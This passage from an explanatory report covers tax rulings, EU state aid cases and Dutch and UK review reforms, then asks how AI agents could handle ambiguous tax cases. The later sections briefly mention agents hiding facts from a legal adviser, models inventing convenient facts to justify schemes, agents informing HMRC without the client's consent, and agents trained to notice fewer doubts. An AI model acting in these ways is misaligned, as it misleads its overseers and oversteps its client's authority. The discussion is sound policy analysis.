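A later amendment to the EU's 2015 rules also brings rulings for individuals into the exchange. Their omission had worried the European Parliament because a very rich person could get a ruling without the home country hearing of it. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed merging all its rules on exchanging tax information into one directive, according to ATOZ's *Directive on administrative cooperation in taxation (DAC) recast proposal* (2026). Outside the EU, HMRC may share clearances from its new service for large investors with other authorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Allows Tax Certainty for Big Projects Already Underway* (2026).

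### How a ruling can be an illegal subsidy

Exchange informs other countries about a ruling but gives them no power to cancel it. The European Commission has a stronger tool in the EU's state aid rules, which generally forbid governments to favour particular companies in ways that distort competition. A government can favour a company by undertaxing it as well as by paying it a grant.

Most rulings are not state aid, because they only apply the ordinary law to a company's facts. A ruling becomes aid if it lets a company pay less tax than the ordinary rules require and other companies in a comparable position do not get the same treatment. The Commission therefore first has to establish what the ordinary rules are, and under the EU courts' case law it must look for them in the country's own tax law, as Lexxion's *Advance Tax Rulings* explains. It cannot judge a Belgian ruling by French law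 or by its own idea of a good tax system.

Belgium's "excess profit" rulings failed this test. Suppose a multinational group's Belgian company made €20 million in profit, and officials estimated that a similar independent company would have made €12 million. The ruling would have exempted the other €8 million from tax, on the theory that it came from belonging to the group. At the Belgian rate of the time, about 34%, this would have saved the company €2.7 million a year for the five years the ruling lasted.

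Belgian law allowed officials to reduce a company's taxable profit in this way only if a related company abroad had included the same profit in its own accounts. The rule was meant to prevent double taxation. The Belgian ruling office never required companies to show that this had happened, so the €8 million might go untaxed. In 2023 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts that hear these cases, agreed with the Commission that the rulings were aid.

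If a ruling is illegal aid, the country that gave it must collect the unpaid tax from the company, with interest. The company loses money even though it did what the authority had approved, while the government that broke the rules receives a windfall.

### Why the Commission lost most of its cases

The Commission's best-known cases concerned five companies.

| Company and country | Commission's decision | Tax at stake | Final result |
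|---|---|---|---|
| Starbucks, Netherlands | 2015 | €20–30 million | Annulled in 2019 |
| Fiat, Luxembourg | 2015 | €20–30 million | Annulled in 2022 |
| Apple, Ireland | 2016 | €13 billion | Upheld in 2024 |
| Amazon, Luxembourg | 2017 | About €250 million | Annulment upheld in 2023 |
| Engie, Luxembourg | 2018 | About €120 million | Annulled in 2023 |

The Commission lost four of the five cases, but Apple accounted for about 97% of the money.

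In the Fiat case, the Commission argued that Luxembourg had approved transfer prices that independent companies would not have agreed on. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, objected that the Commission had tested the prices against its own version of the arm's-length principle, based on OECD guidance, instead of the version in Luxembourg law. It did not decide whether the prices were right. The Court of Justice repeated this criticism in the Amazon case. The General Court had already annulled the Commission's decision in that case on other grounds, and the Court of Justice let the annulment stand because those grounds were sound, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Commission v. Ireland and Others (C-465/20 P)* (2024). In Starbucks, the General Court accepted that the Commission could find faults in a pricing method, but said it also had to show that the faults had reduced the company's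 tax.

Engie's arrangement resembled the Luxembourg structures in the leaked files, because the group deducted payments as interest while the matching income was exempt from tax as if it came from shares. The Commission thought this defeated the purpose of Luxembourg's tax system. The Court of Justice ruled that the Commission must normally accept a country's reading of its own law, unless that reading conflicts with the statute or with how the country's courts and officials usually apply it.

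The Apple case concerned two companies that were incorporated in Ireland but not resident there for tax. Each had an Irish branch and a head office that existed largely on paper and that no country taxed. In 1991 and 2007 Irish officials approved methods that left the head offices with most of the profit from Apple's sales outside the United States. Apple argued that this profit came from intellectual property that people in the United States managed.

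Irish law taxed a foreign company on the profits of its Irish branch, so the Court of Justice had to decide whether the branch or the head office had managed the intellectual property rights. It left out the work of Apple's American parent, which was a different company. The branches had carried out activities connected with those rights, and Apple could not produce consistent evidence that the head offices had made the important decisions. The profit therefore belonged to the branches, and Ireland should have taxed it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Tax rulings* (2024).

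Lawyers disagree about how much the Apple judgment changes. Eubelius' *The Apple judgment* (2024) treats it as consistent with the earlier cases, since countries remain free to define taxable income and Ireland had misapplied its own definition. Cleary Gottlieb thinks Ireland and Apple may have made a tactical mistake. When the case went to the higher court, they did not challenge the General Court's acceptance of the Commission's use of OECD principles, and it was then too late to use the argument that won the Fiat case. If Cleary Gottlieb is right, the Commission might have lost this case too had they challenged that point.

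After the judgments, the Commission closed the Amazon, Fiat and Starbucks investigations in November 2024 and confirmed that the companies had received no selective advantage (Reuters, *EU closes investigations into Amazon, Starbucks and Fiat tax rulings*, 2024). Margrethe Vestager, then in charge of competition policy, maintained that the Apple judgment had vindicated the Commission's challenge to certain aggressive practices (Retail Insight Network). The Commission published its reasons for closing the Amazon and Fiat cases a year later (MLex, *Amazon, Fiat see EU issue more details in closed state aid probes*, 2025). The Dutch tax authority's latest annual report, from May 2026, lists two investigations of Dutch rulings as still open, one begun in 2017 and the other in 2019.

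State aid law therefore works against officials who depart from their own country's law, but it does little about a country whose law is generous to everyone who asks, even if the country made it generous on purpose. Loyens & Loeff was right that the courts had not found Luxembourg's rulings illegal, but in Fiat the judges mainly decided that the Commission had used the wrong test.

The rules also do little for the countries that lose revenue. The Apple money went to Ireland, which had spent eight years arguing that Apple did not owe it, rather than to the countries where Apple sold its products. The process is also slow. The final judgment came 33 years after the first Apple ruling.

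The threat may still make companies more careful. The Court of Justice rejected the argument that recovering the tax violated legitimate expectations, so an Irish official's approval did not protect Apple from EU law. A company that receives a surprisingly favorable ruling now has a reason to ask whether the authority had the power to issue it.

### A second approver in the Netherlands

The Netherlands had centralised its rulings long before LuxLeaks, so that advisers could not shop among inspectors for the best answer. In November 2017 the Paradise Papers, a leak from the offshore law firm Appleby, showed that a single local inspector had signed a ruling for the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble without the specialist team that should have been involved. The ruling reportedly saved the company $169 million in Dutch tax by letting $676 million move untaxed to the Cayman Islands.

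The Dutch government then reviewed about 4,000 rulings and found that officials had issued 78 of them (about 2%) improperly, often on one inspector's signature. The finance minister said he had no sign that the Procter & Gamble ruling was wrong in substance. In *Advance tax rulings*, an article for the Tax Justice Network, Cobham calculated that the 78 rulings would have cost the Netherlands $13 billion in tax if they were all like the Procter & Gamble ruling. He called that assumption heroic, and the figure is probably too high, because journalists would have picked out one of the largest rulings in the leak.

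Under Dutch rules that took effect on 1 July 2019, a company seeking a ruling must have real business activities in the Netherlands, with enough suitable staff for them. The tax authority refuses to rule if saving tax is the only or decisive reason for the transaction, or if the transaction is directly with a company in a listed low-tax country. Two sets of officials check every request for an international ruling, and a central body, the College for International Tax Certainty (*College Internationale Fiscale Zekerheid*), always does the second check.

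The authority also publishes an anonymous summary of each request, including those it refuses and those companies withdraw. Outsiders can therefore see some of the failed requests, which are missing from the Luxembourg files.

The Belastingdienst's *Rulings met een internationaal karakter* reports the figures for 2025.

| Outcome of requests closed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted, fully or partly | 486 | 474 |
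| Refused | 6 | 11 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 64 | 65 |
| Closed without a decision | 20 | 15 |
| Not an international ruling after all | 32 | 26 |
| Total | 608 | 591 |

In 2025, 91 genuine requests, about one in six, ended without a ruling. The authority refused only 11 requests, which by itself makes it look little stricter than Luxembourg, but companies often withdraw when they expect to lose. In 27 of the 91 cases the company had not supplied enough information, and in 20 the request did not fit the law or official policy. In another 24 the two sides could not agree on terms, and in 14 the deal itself fell through.

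The special conditions of 2019 account for only the remaining six. Four companies lacked enough business in the Netherlands, one transaction was too clearly about saving tax, and one involved a low-tax country. These figures could mean that companies that would fail the conditions have stopped applying, or learn informally that they should not. They could also mean that the conditions exclude very little that companies still want.

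An independent committee examined the rulings issued in 2021 and 2022 and found no sign that they conflicted with the law, official policy or earlier court decisions. This finding is better evidence than the refusal rate because the committee could read the files. The committee will now review rulings only once every three years, and its next review will cover 2023 to 2025.

The Dutch authority has relaxed the rules a little since 2019. An amendment of December 2023 allows exceptions to the conditions on tax saving and low-tax countries. Officials first made an exception in 2025, for a company that had disagreed with the authority about interest deductions on a loan from abroad. The two sides settled the dispute for past years and applied the same solution to future ones. The authority argued that the agreement removed the tax saving and so protected Dutch revenue. The exception seems reasonable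 in that case, and because the authority must describe each use in its annual report, outsiders can see whether exceptions become more common.

A second check takes time. In 2025, an ordinary Dutch ruling took six months on average from request to agreement, including the time companies spent answering questions. Kohl often answered requests the same day. The Dutch college also belongs to the same tax authority as the officials it checks. It can catch a careless or overfriendly inspector, but would be of little use if the whole authority, or the government, wanted to attract companies at other countries' expense.

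### Separating the negotiator from the approver

A second approver also adds little if that person helped negotiate the deal. HMRC learned this from its settlement with Goldman Sachs, which concerned an old dispute rather than a planned transaction.

In the 1990s Goldman Sachs used an offshore arrangement to avoid national insurance contributions, the British social security charge, on its staff's bonuses. Other companies with similar arrangements settled in 2005, but Goldman Sachs refused. In November 2010 Dave Hartnett, HMRC's most senior tax official, agreed that the bank would pay the contributions without the interest, which critics estimated at up to £20 million. HMRC officials had wrongly believed that a legal obstacle prevented them from charging it. An internal board refused to approve the deal, but HMRC's commissioners, of whom Hartnett was one, approved it in December.

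A campaign group, UK Uncut Legal Action, asked the High Court to declare the settlement unlawful. In May 2013, the court criticised how HMRC had reached the deal. Hartnett had considered that the Chancellor of the Exchequer might be embarrassed if Goldman Sachs withdrew from a new tax code for banks, which the judge thought was irrelevant to what the bank owed. The judge nevertheless found the settlement lawful. In such cases, a court decides whether officials stayed within their powers, and a poor bargain can still be within those powers.

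By then HMRC had changed its procedure. In 2012 it created the post of Tax Assurance Commissioner, a senior official who oversees large settlements but does not deal with any taxpayer's affairs. Three commissioners, including this one, had to approve any settlement where more than £100 million of tax was at stake. The people who negotiated the settlement could only recommend it. HMRC also began to publish an annual account of how it settles disputes, without naming taxpayers.

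It is hard to tell whether HMRC now gets better settlements, because the terms remain confidential. The old procedure may also have done less damage than its critics feared. A retired judge who examined five large settlements for the National Audit Office in 2012 found all five reasonable, although HMRC had handled some badly. But the reform removes a clear conflict of interest, since an official who has agreed to a deal will find it awkward to reject it.

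Under HMRC's procedure, Kohl could have approved a request only if someone who had never met the advisers had read it and agreed.

### Publish every ruling, or stop giving them?

Cobham thinks internal checks are not enough. He argues that countries should publish all unilateral rulings in force, and abolish them if publication does not stop the abuse. His proposal excludes agreements between two or more countries, where he expects the risks to be much smaller.

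Cobham objects to secrecy mainly because it lets a country show outsiders a respectable tax law while privately giving companies special treatment. Secrecy also invites corruption. He asks how people would react if a single civil servant in a poorer country had secretly given up $676 million of taxable profit, as the Dutch inspector did.

He also doubts that companies need rulings to be certain about their tax. They could get most of that certainty by avoiding risky positions, but many take positions that are only slightly more likely than not to stand up in court. A ruling lets them keep the tax saving without the risk. An authority negotiating a ruling is also at a disadvantage, because the company has not yet done anything that officials could audit.

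This argument works better against the Luxembourg structures than against the bakery group with its new ovens. The bakery had a real reason to overhaul the ovens, and it was legally unclear how to treat the cost. To avoid the risky position, it would have had to give up a deduction that a court might have allowed. The American tax economist Martin Sullivan drew a similar distinction in reply to Cobham. He supported rulings that give certainty about the existing law, and opposed those that grant special relief but are presented as giving certainty. He thought authorities should publish both kinds, with confidential details removed.

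Most of the other replies Cobham collected also favoured publication in some form, though people who answer a tax campaigner on social media are not a representative sample. The tax adviser Heather Self thought it would build trust and that authorities would receive fewer questions, since companies could look up earlier answers. But she warned that some companies, such as drug makers, have genuine secrets. Competitors could learn about a firm's plans from a ruling on where it will hold the patent for a new medicine.

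American practice suggests that removing names solves this problem for ordinary transactions. It works less well for a very large project in a small industry. If HMRC published an anonymous clearance for a £2 billion battery factory, competitors could probably guess the owner. Delaying publication would help, because the project would be public knowledge by then. Authorities could also publish the legal reasoning without the figures, but readers could not then tell whether an approved price was too low.

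Another worry is that companies will stop requesting rulings. International Tax Review reports that disclosure rules are already putting tax directors off them. The Dutch figures suggest that the effect is limited. Companies made 528 requests in 2025, more than six years after the authority began publishing summaries, compared with 583 the year before. Losing some requests may also be welcome, since a company that wants a ruling only if nobody else can see it is the kind of applicant that worries Cobham.

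Abolishing rulings would have greater drawbacks. The Luxembourg structures might well have disappeared, because they would have been too risky without a ruling. But companies with ordinary doubts would have to act first and wait for an audit, or use an agreement between two countries. In the Netherlands, an agreement with at least one other country took 39 months on average in 2025, compared with 11 for a purely Dutch one. Abolition would also conflict with what authorities ask of companies elsewhere. The lawyer Dan Neidle told Cobham that a British bank that failed to seek a ruling on a doubtful point would breach the code of practice for banks.

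Publication therefore seems the better remedy for most rulings. It lets competitors, journalists and other governments see favours that an internal reviewer might tolerate, and companies can still ask about tax questions they are really unsure of. For transfer prices, a published summary reveals little without the figures, so including a second country in the negotiations is probably a stronger check.

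### Why Luxembourg gives fewer rulings

The Luxembourg tax administration's annual reports show a steep fall in rulings, from several hundred a year in the mid-2010s to fewer than a hundred in the early 2020s. Halet testified that PwC alone once submitted 30 to 40 requests every Wednesday. At that rate, it would have exceeded today's annual total of requests within three weeks.

The fall shows that companies use the formal channel far less than they did. It is hard to tell which safeguard caused this, because several changes came close together. From 2015 Luxembourg charged a fee of €3,000 to €10,000, limited rulings to five years, and had a commission rather than one official review requests. It began exchanging information on rulings with other countries soon afterwards. At the end of 2019, it also ended all rulings from before 2015.

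The law that made the rulings valuable changed too. EU countries have adopted rules against hybrid mismatches like the one in the earlier example. Either the parent's country would now tax the €4.875 million or Luxembourg would refuse the deduction, and the group would have no saving to protect with a ruling. So demand might have collapsed even if Luxembourg had kept its rulings secret and let Kohl's successor sign them alone.

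Dutch rulings are subject to the same EU exchange, and companies there still make more than 500 requests a year, so exchange alone is unlikely to explain Luxembourg's fall. The comparison is rough because almost a third of the Dutch requests concern a tax break for innovation, which has little in common with the Luxembourg financing structures.

The fall also does not show that companies pay more tax. They may have moved their financing elsewhere, or kept similar arrangements and relied on their advisers' opinions. In 2021 journalists reported, under the name LuxLetters, that some advisers were sending Luxembourg officials informal "information letters" about their clients' tax treatment instead of applying for rulings. Luxembourg's government denied that such letters replaced rulings. If the journalists were right, some of the old practice had moved to letters that the official count leaves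 out and other countries cannot see.

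## Could an AI agent send an ambiguous case to the tax authority?

An AI agent could already do much of the work of preparing a request to a tax authority, such as collecting the contracts and drafting the text. But the request has to come from the taxpayer, so a person at the firm must agree to it and often sign it. In the best-known design for handling legal doubt, an agent that is unsure about the law asks a legal adviser, not an authority. This account of how an agent would use a tax authority's channels is therefore mostly inferred from the rules for human taxpayers.

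### The Counselor

In *Law-Following AI 1*, Cullen O'Keefe (2022) sketched an agent that checks whether each action it considers is legal. The agent rejects clearly illegal actions and goes ahead when there is no real doubt that an action is legal. If an action may be illegal, the agent gives all the relevant facts to a legal adviser, called the Counselor, and gets an opinion on the likely legal consequences. It then decides by weighing these against the benefit to its user. The Counselor could be a human lawyer, but O'Keefe expects an automated one to work better in the long run.

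The Counselor estimates how a fair legal dispute would end if everyone knew all the relevant facts and both sides had equally good lawyers. It does not find out what a real court or official thinks. O'Keefe prefers an estimate because a definitive answer may require an actual lawsuit, and waiting for one is too expensive. The estimate also excludes the chance that nobody will notice, so an agent relying on it would treat a doubtful deduction the same way whether the risk of an audit was 0.57% or 100%.

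Weighing consequences against benefits works badly for tax, because the main consequence of losing is having to pay what the firm owed anyway. Suppose a deduction would save a firm €1 million, but if the firm claims it and loses, it must pay the tax plus a 20% penalty. Losing leaves the firm only €200,000 worse off than if it had never claimed. An agent that compared expected gains and losses would claim any such deduction with more than one chance in six of success. HMRC wants taxpayers to file on the reading a court would most likely uphold, so it would expect a better than even chance. O'Keefe suggests giving legal risks extra weight but doesn't name a figure. To match HMRC's standard in this example, the agent would have to multiply the penalty by five.

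In a reply to a reader, O'Keefe adds that substantial uncertainty might be enough to decide against an action. That makes sense for dangerous or irreversible actions, but in tax, where the worst outcome is usually a bill, this rule would make firms forgo a lot of lawful business.

Unlike a tax authority's answer, the Counselor's opinion is not binding. But the authority's answer is less neutral, because the authority would be a party to the dispute that the Counselor tries to predict.

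Both routes depend on an honest account of the facts. O'Keefe points out that an agent seeking a favourable opinion might hide what it knows or intends from the Counselor, and treats this as an unsolved technical problem. Tax authorities have the same problem with human applicants, so they don't honour an answer that was based on wrong facts. The firm bears the resulting loss, so it has good reason to check what its agent writes.

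### The cost of stopping to ask

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and three co-authors concede that their proposal would be "much less attractive" if obeying the law made agents far less efficient. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which summarises discussions among more than forty scholars, repeats the objection and suggests that agents should probably not follow every law perfectly, since people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. An agent that stopped to check the tax treatment of every business lunch would apply tax law more strictly than any tax authority does.

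False alarms could cause more delay than real doubts. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a year, and the tax treatment of 50 of them is doubtful. If it flags 90% of the doubtful payments but also 2% of the others, it will stop 244 payments a year, 199 of them unnecessarily. If each one had to wait 28 days for HMRC, suppliers would soon refuse to deal with the firm.

The first check therefore has to be quick. An agent could look at published guidance, then consult an AI legal adviser, then ask the firm's tax manager, and send only the few remaining questions to the authority. A money threshold, like the Dutch bakery's rule on large repair bills, would reduce the number further. The threshold should probably apply to the total payments under a contract, because an agent that misreads a contract will make the same mistake every month. Nobody has tested these suggestions on agents that pay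 bills.

### Can models tell when the law is unclear?

An AI agent can refer an ambiguous case to the tax authority only if it notices the ambiguity. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested how well language models judge doubtful tax positions. They assembled 36 American strategies for reducing tax, 29 of them from the IRS's public list of suspect transactions. For each strategy, they gave the models the facts, the steps and the legal texts it relied on.

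They asked whether each strategy was "viable", meaning that it has a reasonable basis in law, and separately whether it was "correct", meaning that it works under the law. A reasonable basis can protect an American taxpayer from penalties if the taxpayer discloses the position. A strategy that is viable but not correct might escape a penalty and still fail in court, so an agent should at least tell someone about it.

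The researchers then changed one step in each strategy so that no tax expert would defend it. OpenAI's o3 still rated 12 of the 36 altered strategies viable, compared with 14 for Google's Gemini 2.5 and 20 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. While preparing the test, the researchers had seen models make "entirely unwarranted factual assumptions" to justify a strategy that did not work. An agent that does this might never report a doubt, because it would already have filled gaps in the facts with convenient guesses.

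None of these three models labelled a spoiled strategy as correct, but this shows little, because the researchers had reworded the spoiled steps until all three models rejected every one. Without expert analysis to help them, the models labelled between 22 and 31 of the 36 original strategies as correct. They were given only the texts that each strategy relied on, so they may have read those texts accurately even where the wider law would defeat the scheme.

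Whether a model recognizes a case as doubtful also depends on how it interprets statutes. Scholars at the law-following workshop asked whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose. Of the 36 strategies, 21 used the law's wording to avoid tax altogether. An agent that considered only the wording might find nothing doubtful in those 21, but one that also considered what legislators wanted would probably stop.

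The study may understate the difficulty of an agent's task, because the researchers told the models which strategy to examine, whereas an agent paying invoices has to notice for itself that one of them raises a tax question. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the error rates are probably lower now.

Later models have improved on legal tests. According to Lawfare, GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a standard set of legal tasks, and o3 earned several A+ grades in law school exams. But exam candidates are given the questions and don't have to find them. *Learning When Not to Decide*, the 2026 paper on AI systems that assess benefit claims, suggests that deciding when to wait for more facts remains a separate weakness.

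A model may also be accurate about the law but not about what officials accept, because developers cannot train it on confidential clearances or pricing agreements. It might flag an arrangement that officials approve every week, or fail to flag one that they always question.

One easy safeguard would be to have the agent answer both of the researchers' questions about every large transaction, and refer the transaction to a person whenever it answered yes to "viable" and no to "correct". The study did not test this, and it would not help when a model wrongly labels a scheme correct.

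### What developers and HMRC tell AI systems to do

AI companies' published rules give little guidance on unclear law. *Law-Following AI* reports that OpenAI's rules of February 2025 required its models to comply with applicable laws and not to take illegal actions directly. Anthropic's list of principles favored the response least associated with illegal or fraudulent activity. Neither rule would help an agent that cannot tell whether a payment is a royalty. Anthropic has since published a new constitution for its models.

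In *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you’re a software developer*, published in January 2026, HMRC expects AI tax software to tell users when a rule is nuanced or a situation is complicated, and to suggest further investigation or advice from a qualified professional. The software should support human judgement instead of replacing it, and remind users that they are responsible for their returns. HMRC does not suggest that the software should contact HMRC itself.

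### From a doubt to an answer

After an agent notices that a case is ambiguous, several steps remain before the firm has an answer it can use. The division of work in the table is partly inference, because the ruling procedures are written for human applicants.

| Step | What the agent could do | What a person would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| State the facts | Collect contracts and invoices, and draft an account of the transaction | Explain its purpose and confirm that the account is complete |
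| Choose a channel | Compare refusal lists, fees and waiting times | Approve the cost |
| Get consent | Explain what the authority would learn | Agree to disclose it, and sign |
| Hold the transaction | Delay payment within limits the firm has set | Agree a longer delay with the other party |
| Act on the answer | Apply it, and watch for changes in the facts | Decide whether to accept an unfavourable answer |

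The agent could save the firm the most work by drafting the ruling request. But some of the facts may not be written down anywhere. An agent without access to the directors' discussions could in good faith leave out a planned sale of the business, and the omission could still invalidate the ruling.

The American declaration that the facts are complete also limits how much of the work a firm can hand over to an agent. An officer who signed an agent's 60-page account without checking it might not have the personal knowledge that the IRS requires. So the officer would have to spend some of the time the agent saved on checking the account.

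O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares this with Spain's "entities without legal personality". Even if a legislature required AI agents to obey the law, that duty would not make an agent an officer of the company or let it swear to the company's facts.

Before it chooses a channel, an agent has to work out whose law applies. Kolt and colleagues list possible answers, including the country where the system operates, the country where its user is, and the country where its servers are. In tax, the servers' location will often matter less than where the payer and the recipient are resident. A cross-border payment usually concerns both countries, and a ruling from one does not bind the other.

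Some questions will have no suitable channel. For example, the IRS will not rule on an issue the taxpayer has already asked it to resolve with another country under a tax treaty, according to PYA's *IRS 2026 “International No-Rule List” and What It Means for Taxpayers*. An advance pricing agreement would be out of proportion to a single invoice, even one between companies in the same group. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-1* (2026) sets the fee at $121,600 for a new agreement and $57,500 for a small case.

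Consent has to cover more than the transaction, because a request for a ruling in the United States also draws attention to earlier returns and can alert auditors even if the firm withdraws it. A manager who tells an agent to sort out the tax on an invoice has hardly agreed to those risks. The agent should therefore ask for separate permission before sending a request and explain what the authority could do with the information.

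The authority also needs to know that the firm has agreed to the request. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that current technical protocols can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but cannot establish who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly gave it authority to act. The paper proposes a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person. For now, the simplest solution is for a named employee or adviser to send the request.

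If the answer is favourable, the agent would have to check on the day of payment that the transaction still matches the description. If it is unfavourable, a person should decide whether to defend the firm's own reading, because that decision involves the cost of a lawsuit and the firm's relationship with the authority.

### Must an AI tool register as a tax adviser?

In the UK, a business may now have to register before it deals with HMRC for clients. Under the Finance Act 2026, this duty applies to tax advisers who are paid to interact with HMRC about someone else's tax. HMRC's internal manual page *MTAR10100* counts emails, returns, disclosures and tax payments as interaction, including attempts at them. HMRC is phasing in the requirement, and the last registration window ends on 31 March 2027, according to its *Tax advisers*.

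The legal entity that provides the service must register, so an AI agent would never register in its own name. HMRC's *MTAR10300* lists the exceptions, including businesses that only provide tax or accounting software for clients to use. Neither page mentions AI, so the table below is an inference from HMRC's general rules.

| Who runs the agent | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A firm, for its own tax only | No registration, as for an in-house tax team |
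| A firm that uses software from a supplier that only sells software | No registration for either |
| An accountancy firm, for paying clients, with contact with HMRC | The accountancy firm registers |
| A software supplier whose agent itself writes to HMRC for clients | Unclear |

The last case is hard because the supplier could say that it only provides software. HMRC generally requires a business to register if it submits payroll returns for a client, but not if it only runs payroll software. An agent that writes to HMRC on its own looks more like a payroll firm submitting returns. A supplier that also employs people to contact HMRC for clients would lose the software exception anyway, because that exception covers only businesses whose activities all fall within the listed exceptions.

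### A payment due in ten days

Suppose a British games company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The company must pay a foreign studio £500,000 in ten days, under a contract that covers both development work and the right to use the studio's software but does not price them separately. The agent works out that £300,000 might count as a royalty. If it does, the company must withhold 20% of that amount, or £60,000, and pay it to HMRC.

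If the company pays the studio in full and the £300,000 was a royalty, it may have to pay the £60,000 tax itself and try to recover it from the studio. If it withholds the £60,000 when no tax was due, it has underpaid the studio and may have broken the contract.

| Option | Answer within ten days? | Does it bind HMRC? | What HMRC learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-statutory clearance | Unlikely; usually 28 days | Yes, if the company disclosed everything | The whole arrangement |
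| Customer compliance manager | Possible, for a large business | Perhaps, if the reply is a clear written assurance | The whole arrangement |
| Lawyer's opinion | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Filing with disclosure | No answer before payment | No | The doubt, after payment |

A clearance would give the company the firmest answer, but it would probably arrive eighteen days too late. An American company might wait six months for a ruling. It could still apply for one after paying the studio, because the definition quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Annual Procedural Updates* (2025) requires only that the taxpayer apply before filing its return. But it would not know on the tenth day how much to pay, and by paying before the ruling arrived it would lose its protection if the IRS later changed its position.

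If the company is large enough to have a customer compliance manager at HMRC, its tax manager could phone them at once. The compliance manager might recognise the issue from other cases, or might need to consult a specialist and take as long as a clearance would. A cautious verbal reply would help the company decide, but the company could not rely on it in court.

A lawyer can answer in time, and an AI legal adviser can answer in minutes, but their advice doesn't bind HMRC. A human lawyer's advice is normally confidential, but it is less clear how far a conversation with an AI system is protected. The lawyer's opinion is also evidence that the company took care, if HMRC later disagrees and considers a penalty.

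Filing with disclosure means choosing the more likely reading, paying on that basis, and explaining the doubt to HMRC afterwards, as the hotel director did. In the United States, the IRS (2026) publishes rules on when disclosure in a return is adequate to reduce certain penalties. Disclosure does not reduce the tax, and the company still has to decide what to do on the tenth day.

The most practical course is probably to get a lawyer's opinion and ask the studio to accept £440,000 on time and the £60,000 of disputed tax once the question is settled. If the studio refuses, the company can follow the lawyer's view and disclose the doubt. An agent could draft the message to the studio, but changing the payment terms is a commercial decision for a person.

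Whether to apply for a clearance as well depends on whether more payments will follow, which an agent could miss if it looked only at the current invoice. For a single invoice, £60,000 of tax may not justify the effort. But if the contract requires the same payment every quarter for five years, nineteen more are to come, with £1.14 million of tax in doubt. HMRC's answer would come too late for the first payment but well before the second.

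### If the client refuses to ask

Many clients will refuse to let an agent send an ambiguous case to the tax authority, since a firm that is seldom audited usually saves money by keeping quiet. They are generally entitled to refuse, because the law does not require taxpayers to seek a ruling whenever they are unsure.

The agent will often have read the client's contracts and emails, so it could in principle tell the tax authority about an ambiguous case without the client's consent. But refusing to break the law for a client is different from reporting the client. Participants at the Cambridge workshop overwhelmingly agreed that AI chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, duties of loyalty like those a lawyer owes a client. An agent or supplier with such duties could hardly send the client's documents to HMRC over an honest disagreement about the law.

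The workshop also discussed a broader version, in which an AI system would have to balance duties to many groups, perhaps including the general public. The public has an interest in firms paying the tax they owe, so such an agent might sometimes decide to inform the authority. Lawfare presents this as a possible way to achieve the aims of law-following AI.

In tax, sending ambiguous cases to the authority would probably backfire. Firms would stop giving the agent sensitive facts, or would use a different one. The agent would then give worse advice, and the authority would learn little. Cooperative compliance depends on firms choosing to disclose, and a firm could no longer choose if its own software might disclose first. There may be an exception for serious crime, but reasonable doubt about how to tax a royalty would not qualify.

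A better rule would prevent the agent from contacting the authority without permission and limit what it will do for a client that refuses to ask. The version below is a proposal based mainly on HMRC's advice to human taxpayers.

| What the agent concludes | What it does if the client will not ask |
|---|---|
| A court would probably accept the client's reading | Goes ahead and records its reasons |
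| The arguments are evenly balanced, or the point is new | Recommends a note on the return and lets a person decide |
| A court would probably reject the reading | Declines to file on it and returns the task to a person |
| The reading depends on false or hidden facts | Refuses to help with it |

In the second case, an agent could also refuse to file without a note. But HMRC's recommendation to disclose novel readings is not law, and an agent that insisted on disclosure would give HMRC's opinion more force than Parliament has given it. The third row is too strict for the United States, where an agent could act on a merely viable reading if the client agreed to disclose it.

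Under the rule, a determined client can still file the return without the agent's help, but a person has to take responsibility for the weak position. This is an advantage over O'Keefe's sketch, in which the agent weighs the legal risk against the client's benefit and decides for itself.

If an agent writes down every doubt, an auditor who later obtains the file will see what the firm knew, so some firms may prefer agents that notice less. O'Keefe lists a similar open problem, teaching agents to recognise legal uncertainty in a way that does not "incentivize ignorance of the law". A developer could also accidentally train an agent to notice less by rewarding it for finishing tasks without interruption.

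A firm could check its agent for such blind spots, much as tax officials could check the bakery's rule on repair bills. The firm could add invented invoices with known tax problems to a copy of its payment system and count how many the agent reported. It could then show the authority the results without disclosing any real transaction.

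## Could authorities answer AI agents without being overwhelmed or captured?

A tax authority could probably handle many more requests if software answered the routine ones and officials answered the doubtful ones. It could also approve how a firm's agent handles tax, so that fewer cases need an individual answer. Both methods carry a risk of capture, because an agent can query software repeatedly to learn what it accepts, and one mistaken answer can spread to thousands of firms.

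### Cheap requests and scarce officials

AI makes requests easy to write, but someone still has to read them. When a go-kart track in Sydney risked losing its lease in 2026, its supporters used AI to help send the city council 3,682 submissions. The previous record for a development application was 800. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) repeats the track operator's boast that council staff would need 45 days to read the submissions' 345,000 words.

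American federal courts have seen a similar change. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) counts civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, in which at least one party had no lawyer. Their share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, then reached about 17% in the 2025 fiscal year. There were 41,377 such cases that year, 62% more than in 2019, while cases in which every party had a lawyer fell by 3%. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) finds a similar rise among plaintiffs alone, from 11.33% before generative AI became widespread to 16.94% afterward. The timing suggests that AI contributed, but these counts do not show how many people used it.

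Causes other than AI are easier to see at the ombudsmen. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2024. People were using AI to prepare detailed complaints, but they also knew more about their rights, and Parliament had reformed housing law.

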